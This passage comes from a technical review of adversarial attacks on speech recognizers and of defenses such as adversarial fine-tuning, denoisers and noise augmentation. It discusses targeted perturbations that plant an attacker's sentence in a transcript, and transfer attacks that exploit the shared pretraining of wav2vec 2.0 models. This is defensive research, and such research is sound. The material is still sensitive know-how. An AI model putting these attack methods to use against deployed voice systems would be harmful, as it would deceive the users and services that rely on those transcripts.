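Fine-tuning the recognizer kept most of the attacker's words out of the transcript, but the remaining errors still amounted to more than two thirds of the words spoken. This defense might protect a voice assistant from planted commands, but a captioning service would still be unusable. With the frozen recognizer, about one word in four was wrong. That is over five times the undefended model's 4.5% error rate on clean audio, but a reader could probably follow much of the transcript. The noise at this limit is also far from subtle, at about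 14 dB on the reference utterance.

The fine-tuning used attacks of seven steps, but both defended models gave some protection against an attack with about 70 times as many steps. A test with PGD-7 alone could not have shown this, because PGD-7 failed to make even the undefended recognizer output the target sentence.

The protection did not extend to much louder noise. At a maximum change of 0.1, five times the largest limit used in training, PGD-500 reduced the target WER to 10.0% for the adversarially fine-tuned recognizer and 16.5% for the undefended one, so the fine-tuned recognizer's output was slightly closer to the attacker's sentence. This may be because training against small perturbations makes the loss change more smoothly as the audio changes. Small perturbations would then do less damage, but the gradient might be easier to follow to the target in a long attack with a large limit.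 The noise can be stronger than the speech at this limit, so the result matters little for attacks that have to go unnoticed.

The defended models also add faint random noise, at a level of 0.001, to their input, so some of their improvement over the undefended rows may come from this noise. The noise cannot explain the gap between 68.8% and 25.4%, because both of the models with those results use it.

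The paper's tables and text show that the frozen-recognizer defense, the best one, decreased ground-truth WER against PGD-7, but the abstract mistakenly reports a mean absolute increase of 22.3%. The abstract of the conference version, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition System using Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022), still has this error.

The abstract's other figures are also averages over several limits. Against PGD-500, the frozen-recognizer defense lowered ground-truth WER by 45 points on average and raised target WER by 68. At the 0.01 limit alone, the changes were 72 and 59 points. Such averages depend heavily on which limits the researchers include, because a very faint attack does little damage and a very loud one may defeat every defense.

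### Why training the denoiser may work better

Surprisingly, the best defense against PGD did not modify the recognizer. Several explanations fit Joshi and colleagues' results, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

Fine-tuning the recognizer requires the same parameters to transcribe clean speech and to resist attacks, and learning the second task may damage the first. Freezing the recognizer and training only the denoiser avoids this damage to the recognizer. The denoiser's task is also simpler, since it only has to convert altered audio into audio the recognizer already handles well. Because its training signal comes through the recognizer, the denoiser can learn to remove the parts of the perturbation that cause errors and leave the rest. When both networks are trained, the recognizer may become less accurate on the clean speech it originally learned from, and the denoiser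 then has to adapt to a recognizer that keeps changing.

The tandem is also a bigger model, and Mądry and colleagues found that image classifiers needed considerably more capacity to resist PGD than to classify clean images. A fair test would compare the tandem with a fine-tuned recognizer that has the same total number of parameters.

Another difference is that the denoiser had already trained on stored attacks of up to 200 steps before the joint fine-tuning began, whereas the recognizer fine-tuned on its own had trained only on seven-step attacks. Some of the resistance to PGD-500 may therefore come from the earlier, stronger examples, even though training on them gave no protection by itself.

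The tandem may be harder to attack only because it is deeper. Gradients that pass through two networks can become less useful to an attacker, as Olivier and Raj suspected with attention models, so the attack would miss perturbations that exist. PGD-500 is a fairly good check against this, since it uses the full gradients and has many steps to recover from bad ones. Restarting from random points, trying a different loss and transferring perturbations from other models would make the check stronger. If transferred perturbations did more damage than PGD-500, some of the apparent robustness would be due to the weakness of the attack.

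### What 100 utterances can establish

Joshi and colleagues computed all of these figures on 100 test utterances, which is enough to trust the largest differences. The 43-point gap in ground-truth WER between the two defended models is very unlikely to be due to chance, especially since both transcribed the same recordings. The gap could be misleading only if most of it came from a few utterances with extremely long wrong outputs.

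The reversal at a limit of 0.1 is much less certain. If every attack either planted the whole sentence or failed completely, target WERs of 16.5% and 10.0% would mean about 16 and 10 failures, and differences of that size are common by chance in samples of 100. It is safer to conclude that fine-tuning gave no protection at that limit than that it did harm.

Rare failures are even harder to measure. If none of 100 attacks produced its target sentence, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. Even a rate that low would matter to an attacker who can prepare many recordings and needs only one to work.

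The choice of recordings is another limitation. LibriSpeech's test-clean set has 40 speakers, with about 65 recordings each. If the researchers took the first 100 files in their usual order, the whole evaluation probably uses only two speakers reading audiobooks. The results provide little evidence about whether the defense works equally well for other speakers, accents or recording conditions.

### Other recognizers trained with PGD

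Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023), in *MIXPGD*, applied adversarial training throughout the training of a CTC recognizer with convolutional and recurrent layers. They compared ordinary training with four kinds of adversarial training, each for 25 passes through LibriSpeech data. FGSM and PGD training raise the CTC loss on the correct transcript. Feature scattering, a method from image recognition, ignores the transcript and looks for audio whose predictions differ as much as possible from those on the clean recording. Their own method, mixPGD, adds the two objectives:

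L_new = L_CTC + β · L_OT

L_OT is the optimal-transport distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of predictions into the other, and β is 1. The altered audio must make the transcript less likely and move the predictions away from those for the original audio. The parameter update uses only the CTC loss. The table gives WERs, with white-box attacks in the middle two columns and a transfer attack in the last.

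| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Transferred PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.8% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 46.4% |
| FGSM | 33.7% | 40.3% | 40.5% | 34.1% |
| PGD | 33.2% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 33.3% |
| Feature scattering | 30.0% | 45.3% | 47.6% | 58.7% |
| mixPGD | 29.0% | 35.3% | 35.4% | 29.4% |

PGD training removed most of the damage from white-box attacks but raised WER on clean audio by 4.4 points. mixPGD removed more of the damage, with almost no increase in clean WER. Its advantage depended on using optimal-transport distance to measure the difference between predictions. When Huq and colleagues used the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, WER under PGD-20 rose to 40.1%, about the same as with plain PGD training.

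These results look better than those for the hybrid recognizer mainly because the attacks are much weaker. The limit was 0.00004 in both training and testing. On the waveform of the reference utterance, that would mean an SNR of 62 dB and a change only slightly larger than the smallest one a 16-bit file can store. Huq and colleagues do not make clear whether the limit applies to the waveform or to the mel spectrogram. If it applies to the waveform, their undefended recognizer must have been extremely fragile. The small limit may also explain why one-step training did as well as PGD training, since several steps have less room to find an attack that one step misses.

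The paper's description of mixPGD doesn't quite fit that limit either. The attack starts by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, two and a half times the permitted maximum, and the printed procedure never brings the audio back within the limit. The researchers' software may have done so, in which case about 70% of the values began at the edge of their range. The recognizer was also weak, getting more than a quarter of words wrong on clean audio. The study is encouraging evidence that a better training attack can reduce the usual loss of accuracy, but it included no targeted attacks, so it doesn't show whether the training protects against planted commands.

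Attackers can also use adversarial training. An audio CAPTCHA asks website visitors to type the words they hear, and *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) describes one that adds adversarial perturbations so that a bot's recognizer will fail. The bot's operator can adversarially train the recognizer to read the CAPTCHA anyway. The researchers trained five recognizers this way. Training with PGD helped all five solve more CAPTCHAs, and adversarial training was more effective overall than processing the audio to remove the noise.

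That test favoured adversarial training because training used the same PGD settings that produced the CAPTCHAs. Like any attacker, the CAPTCHA designers could also respond by computing new perturbations against the trained recognizer, though these would add some minor distortion to the audio.

Recent studies use larger pretrained models, and their results depend strongly on what the attacker can access. Nafez and colleagues attacked their models directly after PGD fine-tuning and still found WERs of 54% to 62%. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports WERs of 8% to 10% for adversarially trained Whisper models, but the PGD perturbations in that test were generated on the original, undefended model.

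## Adversarial examples as extra training data for noisy speech

Developers can also train on adversarial examples for a reason unrelated to attackers: to make a recognizer more accurate on ordinary recordings from buses, cafés and poor microphones. The training loop is almost the same as in training for security, but researchers measure success on recordings that nobody has tampered with. A single cheap gradient step may be enough for this, because no attacker will search for the perturbations it misses. For the same reason, a good result is no evidence of resistance to attack. (The reverse question, whether training on ordinary noise helps against attackers, is the subject of *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024).)

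### Two updates for every batch

The basic method comes from Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*. They used hybrid recognizers with about 2,000 speech-sound states. An existing model had already aligned the transcripts with the audio, so every frame had one correct label, and the loss was the same kind that image classifiers use. For each batch, the program does the following:

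1. It runs the network on the spectral features and updates the parameters as usual.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the features.
3. It moves every feature by +ε or −ε, whichever raises the loss. This is FGSM.
4. It runs the network on the altered features and updates the parameters again, with the same labels.

The network's input for one frame was 40 mel-band values from each of 11 neighbouring frames, or 440 numbers. With ε at 0.3, a value of 5.2 becomes either 5.5 or 4.9. If the features are natural logarithms of energy, this changes the energy in a band by about 1.3 dB. Noise as strong as the speech would raise it by 3 dB, so the perturbation is small compared with the changes in a noisy recording. The backward pass for the first update can also compute the feature gradient, in which case training takes about twice as long as normal.

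Label leaking could make this training less useful, but it cannot inflate the results, because the test recordings contain no such perturbations.

### Results on two noisy benchmarks

Aurora-4 consists of Wall Street Journal sentences read aloud, with simulated noise and a change of microphone in some recordings. Sun and colleagues trained on 7,138 sentences that already included noisy speech at SNRs of 10 to 20 dB, so the adversarial examples supplemented ordinary noise augmentation. The table gives word error rates.

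| Training | Clean | Noise | Other microphone | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.21% | 6.08% | 6.41% | 18.11% | 11.05% |
| With adversarial examples | 3.51% | 5.84% | 5.79% | 14.75% | 9.49% |
| Teacher-student | 2.86% | 5.49% | 5.25% | 15.80% | 9.70% |
| Teacher-student, adversarial examples | 3.08% | 5.42% | 4.89% | 13.09% | 8.50% |
| Teacher-student, random signs | 3.62% | 5.69% | 5.60% | 14.89% | 9.48% |

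Training on adversarial examples lowered the average WER by 14%. More than 90% of the improvement came from the set with both noise and a different microphone. The noisy sets count six times as much as the others in the average because they contain six times as many recordings. Accuracy on clean speech fell slightly.

The gain was smaller on CHiME-4, which includes real tablet recordings from buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and streets. WER fell by a relative 5.7% on the real recordings, from 30.55% to 28.82%, and by 5.3% on the simulated ones. It fell in all four environments, from half a point in the street to three points on the bus.

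The last three rows of the table come from teacher-student training, which requires clean and noisy versions of the same sentences. A teacher network trained on clean speech assigns probabilities to the speech sounds in each frame. The student network receives the noisy version and learns to match both the correct label and the teacher's probabilities. Adding adversarial examples to this training lowered the average WER from 9.70% to 8.50%.

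The random-sign row is a control. The program still moved every feature by 0.3 and updated the network twice per batch, but it chose the sign at random. This reduced the average WER only to 9.48%, so most of the benefit of adversarial examples came from the direction of the perturbation, not from the extra updates or data.

The control tested random perturbations only at the ε that Sun and colleagues had tuned for adversarial examples, so it does not show that adversarial examples are better than random noise of any strength. At the same size, random perturbations have a much weaker effect. In a linear model with 440 equally weighted inputs, random signs typically shift the output only about 1/21 as far as adversarial signs do (21 is roughly the square root of 440). Larger random perturbations might therefore have helped more on the noisiest set, but they would probably have reduced accuracy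 elsewhere, since the random signs had already raised clean WER from 2.86% to 3.62%.

### Attention models and phoneme representations

These early systems were small, and later researchers tried the idea on recognizers that output whole transcripts. Kürzinger and colleagues reported that WER on ordinary recordings of talks fell from 18.3% to 16.5%, a relative reduction of about 10%. However, their comparison model was more than three times as large, so adversarial training may not be the cause.

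Their results in noise add to this doubt. With the same decoding settings for both models, the version trained on mixed CTC and attention perturbations had a lower WER than the comparison model by 2.1 points on the original recordings, 2.6 points with faint white noise (30 dB) and 2.5 points with loud white noise (5 dB). If the training had specifically taught the model to cope with noise, the advantage should have grown as the noise got louder. The smaller model may have suited the 200 hours of training data better.

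Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training*, perturbed a representation inside the recognizer instead of its input. Their model, SpeechLM, first converts audio into a representation of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, which a later network turns into text with CTC. One gradient step changes each value in the phoneme representation by up to 0.01 to raise the CTC loss. The step also uses a second version of the recording, to which WavAugment, an audio-augmentation tool, has added noise, reverberation or another distortion. It is designed to find perturbations that affect the model's predictions similarly for both versions.

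They fine-tuned the model on 100 hours of LibriSpeech and tested it on eight other datasets, including CHiME-4, business meetings and earnings calls. Some of the paper's averages do not match its results for the individual datasets, so the table also gives recalculated averages.

| Training | CHiME-4 WER | Average WER as printed | Average WER recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecAugment (masks parts of the spectrogram) | 45.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
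| WavAugment | 35.7% | 34.2% | 34.0% |
| Adversarial examples after Sun and colleagues | 46.1% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| WavAugment-guided phoneme adversarial training | 32.7% | 32.6% | 32.6% |

By the recalculated figures, the new method lowered average WER by 7% compared with the older kind of adversarial example, not by the 10% that Qi and colleagues report. More than two thirds of that difference came from CHiME-4, where WavAugment alone achieved most of the improvement. Compared with WavAugment, the method's advantage was 1.4 points, or about 4%. (The abstract's figure of 6.28% matches neither the absolute nor the relative improvement in the paper's tables.)

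The older method had almost no effect here. The printed average was 36.47% without adversarial training and 36.24% with it, and on CHiME-4 the method did no better than SpecAugment. Qi and colleagues may not have repeated the 2018 method exactly, because they describe it as perturbing the waveform, while the original perturbed spectral features. The training data also differed, since LibriSpeech has little background noise and Aurora-4's training set contained plenty. Small adversarial perturbations may help a recognizer learn more from the noisy speech in its training data but be unable to replace that speech.

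### Virtual adversarial training

The methods above all need to know the correct transcript in order to raise its loss. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement by looking for the perturbation r that most changes the model's own prediction. Training adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

maximum over r of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + r) ), with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε

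KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. Suppose a model gives the letters a and b probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the perturbation changes them to 0.6 and 0.4. The penalty is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The penalty does not depend on which letter is correct, so developers can apply it to untranscribed recordings. It also encourages consistency even where the model is wrong, so the ordinary loss has to correct the mistakes.

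The gradient of the divergence is zero at r = 0, where the two predictions are identical, so the search has to start from a small random shift. Miyato and colleagues' method adds a modest amount of computation, at most two additional forward and backward passes.

The Signal Processing and Speech Communication Laboratory's *Virtual Adversarial Training Applied to Neural Higher-Order Factors for Phone Classification* (2016) reports an early success in speech. It used the penalty to prevent overfitting and reached a 13.0% error rate at identifying individual speech sounds in TIMIT, a standard dataset for that task. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *SCADA*, applied the penalty to augmented speech in a full recognizer and reduced errors on LibriSpeech by 12%. They gave the decoder the correct earlier tokens when computing the perturbation, which makes the gradient more stable but requires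 transcripts after all.

Kim, Shim and Chang (2023), in *General-purpose Adversarial Training for Enhanced Automatic Speech Recognition Model Generalization*, point out another problem. A fixed limit on the norm of r gives recordings of different lengths different amounts of noise. With an L2 limit and evenly spread noise, a 20-second recording gets half the noise amplitude of a 5-second one. They therefore trained a small network to produce perturbations that raise the recognizer's loss, with a penalty for changing the features. They discard this network after training.

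Their comparison used wav2vec 2.0 base, fine-tuned on 100 hours of LibriSpeech:

| Training | WER, test-clean | WER, test-other | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 6.4% | 14.9% | 11.8 hours |
| SpecAugment | 6.1% | 13.3% | 11.8 hours |
| SpecAugment and virtual adversarial training | 5.8% | 13.0% | 28.6 hours |
| SpecAugment and learned perturbations | 5.3% | 12.4% | 25.1 hours |

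Virtual adversarial training lowered both word error rates by 0.3 points but took more than twice as long as SpecAugment alone. The learned perturbations did better, but part of that gain may not come from adversarial directions. When Kim and colleagues kept only the penalty for changing the features, the small network soon learned to output its input unchanged, yet the recognizer's error rates still fell to 5.8% and 12.9%, perhaps because it processed every recording twice per update. With only the adversarial objective, the error rates rose to 6.4% and 13.7%.

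None of these LibriSpeech results tests how well a recognizer copes with street or café noise.

### Why worst-case directions might help

Background noise doesn't follow the gradient of a recognizer's loss, so it is not obvious why training on the worst direction should help with it. Nafez and colleagues derive an approximation that suggests one answer. For a small L∞ limit, adversarial training amounts to minimizing

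average of [ L(x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁ ]

The second term adds up the absolute sensitivity of the loss to every input value. To the same approximation, no perturbation within the limit can raise the loss by more than this term. Lowering the term therefore also protects against small natural noise. With random signs, increases and decreases in the loss cancel on average, and only a weaker effect proportional to ε² remains. This would explain why random signs did so little on Aurora-4.

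Real noise is usually far too large for that approximation. The best evidence comes from images. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tested 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The corruptions were about ten times as large as the perturbations used in training, but adversarial training still improved accuracy on all four groups of corruptions. Penalizing the gradient directly helped much less, so the formula cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that moving a model's decision boundary away from an input in the direction where it is closest also moves it further away in most other directions.

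They also found that well-chosen random noise can work better than adversarial training. On small images, accuracy under corruption was 74.6% with ordinary training, 83.4% with the best standard adversarial training, and 85.0% when Gaussian noise was added to half of the training images. On a set of larger images, the figures were 47.5%, 48.4% and 55.2%. The corruptions in the test included Gaussian noise, which gave this method an advantage. When every training image had noise of the same strength, the model adapted to that strength and did worse. For speech, this suggests that the fairest comparison for adversarial examples is a mixture of clean recordings and recordings with noise at many levels.

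*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that adversarial training makes image models more robust to fine-grained noise but less robust to smooth changes such as fog and reduced contrast. This pattern does not seem to carry over to speech. The closest equivalent in speech is probably a different microphone, which raises or lowers each frequency band by a constant amount throughout the recording. On Aurora-4, training on adversarial examples reduced errors by 9.7% when only the microphone changed and by 3.9% when there was only noise.

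### When ε becomes too large

A large perturbation can make one sound resemble another. If the altered features of a "b" look like those of a "p", training the network to label them "b" teaches it to confuse the two sounds in ordinary speech. The best ε is therefore a compromise between varying the training data and keeping sounds distinct. For noisy speech, it may be much smaller than the limit a developer would choose for security.

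Kireev and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on small images depends on how much each pixel may change. A limit of 1/255 of the pixel range raised accuracy under corruption from about 75% to 82.7%, but the usual security setting of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than no adversarial training. This may explain why *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that adversarial training can make image models less robust to corruption. Kireev and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind used ready-made robust models without adjusting the limit.

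The experiments on speech cover a narrower range. On CHiME-4, Sun and colleagues saw consistent gains for ε below 0.25 and chose 0.1, a third of the best value for Aurora-4. Qi and colleagues got average WERs of 34.4%, 32.6% and 33.2% with limits of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015. All three were better than the 36.5% without adversarial training, so the limits were probably too small to do harm. Qi and colleagues appear to have compared the limits on the test data, which may make the best result look slightly too good.

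### Whether the gain survives more training data

Most of these gains come from recognizers with little training data. Aurora-4's training set contains only about 15 hours of speech. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial regularization for attention based end-to-end robust speech recognition*, tested FGSM and virtual adversarial training on attention models for Mandarin. With the smaller of two training sets, they reduced character errors by 18.4% on noisy speech and 16.7% on clean speech. With the larger, more varied set, the reduction was 7.0% to 12.2%, depending on the test set.

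Kim and colleagues also varied the amount of transcribed speech. The table gives the relative reduction in WER from their learned perturbations, calculated from the total over four LibriSpeech development and test sets.

| Recognizer | 100 hours | 960 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, attention | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| Conformer, attention | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 3.1% | 4.5% |

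The paper reports 9.8% for the Transformer with 100 hours, but its WERs imply 8.4%. The gain shrank clearly for the Transformer but only slightly for the Conformer and wav2vec 2.0 base. The increase for the large model means little, because its error rates changed by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on most sets and the paper rounds them to one decimal place.

Even 960 hours of audiobooks is far less than the 680,000 hours of varied internet audio used to train Whisper. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* notes that training on such large, varied data has already made large recognizers much better at handling natural noise, though not adversarial noise. No published study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have tested whether adversarial examples further reduce these recognizers' errors on noisy speech. Recent work on adversarial fine-tuning of large recognizers, such as that by Nafez and colleagues, aims to improve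 security.

The benefit for a model like Whisper would probably be small. Adversarial examples could still help developers adapt a large recognizer to a language or setting with only a few hours of transcribed speech, since the largest gains came from small datasets. Training with recorded noise at a range of levels is simpler and worked better in the image experiments, so developers should first compare the two methods using the same computing time.

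## Whether ordinary training methods also resist attacks

Developers already train recognizers on noisy recordings, on very large datasets and on several tasks at once, because these methods improve accuracy in everyday use. These methods take far less computation than adversarial training, which requires attacking every recording in every pass through the data. If one of them also made recognizers hard to attack, the extra computation would be difficult to justify.

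### Noise robustness and adversarial robustness

A recognizer has noise robustness if it makes few errors on recordings with random or natural distortion. It has adversarial robustness if it makes few errors under the worst distortion that the perturbation budget allows. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both in terms of the error set E, which contains every input the model gets wrong:

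Noise robustness = probability that a randomly distorted input lies outside E

Adversarial robustness = probability that the nearest point of E is more than ε away from an undistorted input

A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second because a recording has so many dimensions. Take the ten-second reference utterance, with 160,000 samples and an RMS level of 0.05, and add white noise at a level of 0.005, for an SNR of 20 dB. The L2 norm of the noise is 0.005 × √160,000 = 2. Suppose the model is linear, so a flat boundary separates correct outputs from errors. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part has a standard deviation of just 0.005. If the model's error rate is μ in noise of level σ, the distance to the nearest error is

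d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With errors on 1% of noisy copies, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, so d is 0.0116. An attacker who puts all the noise into that one direction needs only about 1/170 of its amplitude, which gives an SNR of 65 dB. Spread evenly over the recording, this would change each sample by about the smallest step a 16-bit file can store.

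Making a model much more robust to noise hardly protects it from attack. If it fails on one noisy copy in a million instead of one in a hundred, d only doubles, and the attack still works at about 58 dB.

Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors of several image classifiers were at roughly the distances this formula predicts. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) likewise concludes that nonlinear classifiers can withstand random noise even on inputs very close to their decision boundary. Speech recognizers may depart further from the formula, since Carlini and Wagner found that DeepSpeech is far from linear.

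For any model, a theorem about Gaussian noise implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance d of an error, where d depends on the noise level and the error rate. For the typical noisy copy of the reference utterance to be safe from every perturbation at an SNR of 27 dB, the error rate in white noise at 20 dB would have to be below 1 in 10^6,900. No test could measure such a low rate, so good results on noisy speech cannot establish that a model resists attacks.

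Robustness to noise and robustness to attacks are related. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training each improved both. Gaussian noise improved noise robustness more, while adversarial training increased the distance from an input to the nearest error more. Noise augmentation should therefore make a speech recognizer somewhat harder to attack.

### Noise augmentation on four recognizers

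Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested this on four recognizers from the SpeechBrain toolkit. One was a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model with CTC. Two were attention models with convolutional and recurrent layers, which differed only in their token vocabularies and language models. The last was a Transformer.

They trained each recognizer in three ways on 100 hours of LibriSpeech: without augmentation, with speed changes of 5% in either direction, and with speed changes, background noise and reverberation together. They then ran 300 targeted Carlini and Wagner attacks on each of the 12 resulting models, with up to 3,000 iterations per attack. In the table, "full" means all three kinds of augmentation, and "iterations" is the average number of iterations before the first success.

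| Recognizer | Augmentation | WER on noisy speech | Attack success | Iterations | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | None | 5.4% | 100% | 155 | 18.5 dB |
| | Speed | 5.1% | 99.6% | 343 | 14.1 dB |
| | Full | 5.1% | 100% | 158 | 18.3 dB |
| Attention, 5,000 tokens | None | 19.5% | 88.3% | 454 | 9.3 dB |
| | Speed | 20.0% | 86.0% | 323 | 9.5 dB |
| | Full | 11.5% | 74.0% | 479 | 6.7 dB |
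| Attention, 1,000 tokens | None | 21.1% | 98.3% | 107 | 19.4 dB |
| | Speed | 20.0% | 99.6% | 113 | 18.8 dB |
| | Full | 14.4% | 96.0% | 186 | 15.9 dB |
| Transformer | None | 19.9% | 100% | 19 | 28.9 dB |
| | Speed | 19.5% | 100% | 18 | 27.2 dB |
| | Full | 18.9% | 100% | 20 | 27.6 dB |

Full augmentation helped most on the attention model with 5,000 tokens. The attack failed on 78 recordings instead of 35, a difference too large to be sampling error, and the successful perturbations were louder. The other attention model also required louder perturbations, but the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. These two recognizers were also the only ones that became substantially more accurate on noisy speech, which fits the idea that robustness to noise and robustness to attacks are related. The Transformer's accuracy on noisy speech improved little, and under attack it output the attacker's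 sentence every time.

The wav2vec 2.0 results are harder to explain. Speed changes alone more than doubled the number of iterations and lowered the segmental SNR by 4.5 dB, yet the full regime, which also includes speed changes, had almost no effect. Noise and reverberation may have cancelled the benefit. The table reflects only one trained model for each condition, so the gain could also be due to chance.

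Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation improves adversarial robustness across the board and recommend it as a standard part of training. The recommendation is reasonable, since augmentation improved accuracy on noisy speech and never made attacks much easier. But the conclusion is too strong, because attacks on the augmented models still succeeded 74% to 100% of the time. The choice of recognizer also mattered far more than augmentation. The two attention models differed by 10 dB before any augmentation, three times the largest gain from the full augmentation regime.

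The study measured only targeted attacks, so it doesn't show whether the transcripts remained usable when the attacker's sentence failed to appear.

### Large and varied training data

The variety of Whisper's training data did not reliably protect it from attacks. The models handle noisy and unfamiliar recordings very well, even though their developers did not add artificial noise to the training audio. But the targeted attacks by Olivier and Raj described earlier succeeded on most of the recordings they tried.

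*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader comparison, testing recognizers on 114 kinds of difficult audio, including accents, distant microphones, street noise and special effects. It also tests them against untargeted white-box PGD at SNRs of 10 to 40 dB and against universal perturbations, which are trained to cause errors on every recording. For the attacks, the table gives the average rise in WER in percentage points. For ordinary distortions, it gives a score that counts errors more heavily when the audio still sounds good, so these scores can be compared only with each other. Lower is better for both measures. Parakeet and Canary are recognizers from Nvidia, and HuBERT is a self-supervised encoder similar to wav2vec 2.0.

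| Recognizer | Clean WER | Ordinary distortions | PGD on each recording | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 8.0% | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet transducer | 5.9% | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Canary | 6.0% | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| HuBERT extra-large | 8.4% | 33.5 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

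A recognizer's score on noisy speech is a poor predictor of how well it will resist attacks. Whisper large handled ordinary distortions best and wav2vec 2.0 large handled them worst, but PGD did much more damage to Whisper large. Whisper base was weak against both ordinary distortions and PGD, so these results don't show that noise robustness makes a model easier to attack. Yet Whisper base resisted universal perturbations better than any other model in the table.

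Nor is wav2vec 2.0 safe, since Olivier and Raj's longer targeted attack succeeded every time on the large model.

Shah and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more robust, while the amount of training data had only a minor influence. Image models show a similarly slow improvement. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits this formula to results from a mixture of attacks:

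attack success (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

Increasing the number of images from a million to a billion would lower the success rate from 36.6% to 27.1%. Recent results on speech are similar. Nafez and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish speech instead of 30 lowered WER under transfer attacks by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Whisper large had a WER of 53% under perturbations computed on Whisper small.

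### Self-supervised pre-training and transfer attacks

Self-supervised pre-training, the method behind wav2vec 2.0, seems to weaken recognizers' protection against targeted attacks developed on other models. Targeted perturbations for older CTC recognizers did not transfer even between models whose training differed only in the random seed, so an attacker who wanted a recognizer to output a chosen sentence needed that exact model.

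Olivier and Raj found the first exceptions among wav2vec 2.0 models. When two recognizers started from the same pretrained encoder, targeted perturbations computed on one gave target WERs of 48% to 61% on the other. Olivier and Raj also attacked the public encoder directly, without using a transcript, by pushing its internal vectors away from their values on clean audio. At an SNR of 20 dB, this raised the WER of two recognizers fine-tuned from that encoder to 82% and 96%, while five other recognizers stayed below 24%.

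In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier and colleagues built a stronger transfer attack. They optimized perturbations for 85 LibriSpeech recordings for 10,000 steps against wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together, and used a third model to select the version most likely to transfer. They also kept dropout on, which randomly disables parts of a network, preventing the perturbation from relying on details of one model. The noise averaged 30 dB.

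They then ran the recordings through 12 other recognizers and measured success as 100% minus the target WER. Six models with the same kind of pre-training data as the surrogates scored 50% to 81%. Two self-supervised models with partly or wholly different pre-training data scored about 20%, and four without self-supervised pre-training scored 6% to 8%. This measure counts partial matches to the target, so the attack was less precise than the abstract's "80% accuracy" may suggest. It was still very effective at causing errors, since all eight self-supervised models had ground-truth WERs of at least 100%.

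The accuracy of the models does not explain the difference. Olivier and colleagues compared a wav2vec 2.0 model trained from scratch, which had a clean WER of 11.3%, with a pretrained one that used only ten hours of transcribed speech and had a WER of 11.1%. Perturbations from the large pretrained models had a character-level success rate of about 43% on the pretrained model and 7% to 11% on the one trained from scratch. Two unrelated sentences score 15% to 20% on this measure, so the attack failed on the model trained from scratch.

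Their explanation is that an attack transfers between two models only if both rely on the same features of the audio, and a targeted attack on a sentence needs many such features at once. A model trained only to transcribe can rely on various subsets of the features, so separately trained recognizers may share few of them. Self-supervised training requires a model to predict missing parts of the speech itself, which should push different models towards the same, fuller set.

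A small experiment supports the idea that the difficulty of the target affects whether an attack transfers. Among five Conformers trained without self-supervision, an attack that only had to add "But" to the start of the transcript transferred 18% of the time, whereas earlier attempts to transfer whole sentences had failed completely. Olivier and colleagues did not measure the overlap in features directly, so its role remains a hypothesis.

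The effect of pre-training can therefore depend on the attacker's access to the model. The wav2vec 2.0 models did comparatively well when Shah and colleagues attacked them with full access, but an attacker without access can exploit the models' similarity to public ones.

### Training on several tasks at once

Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, tried to make the encoder itself harder to attack by training it for several tasks. Their recognizer had a shared Conformer encoder with three outputs: a CTC layer, an attention decoder and a classifier that distinguished American from Indian accents. The training loss was

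a · [ c · L_CTC + (1 − c) · L_attention ] + (1 − a) · L_accent

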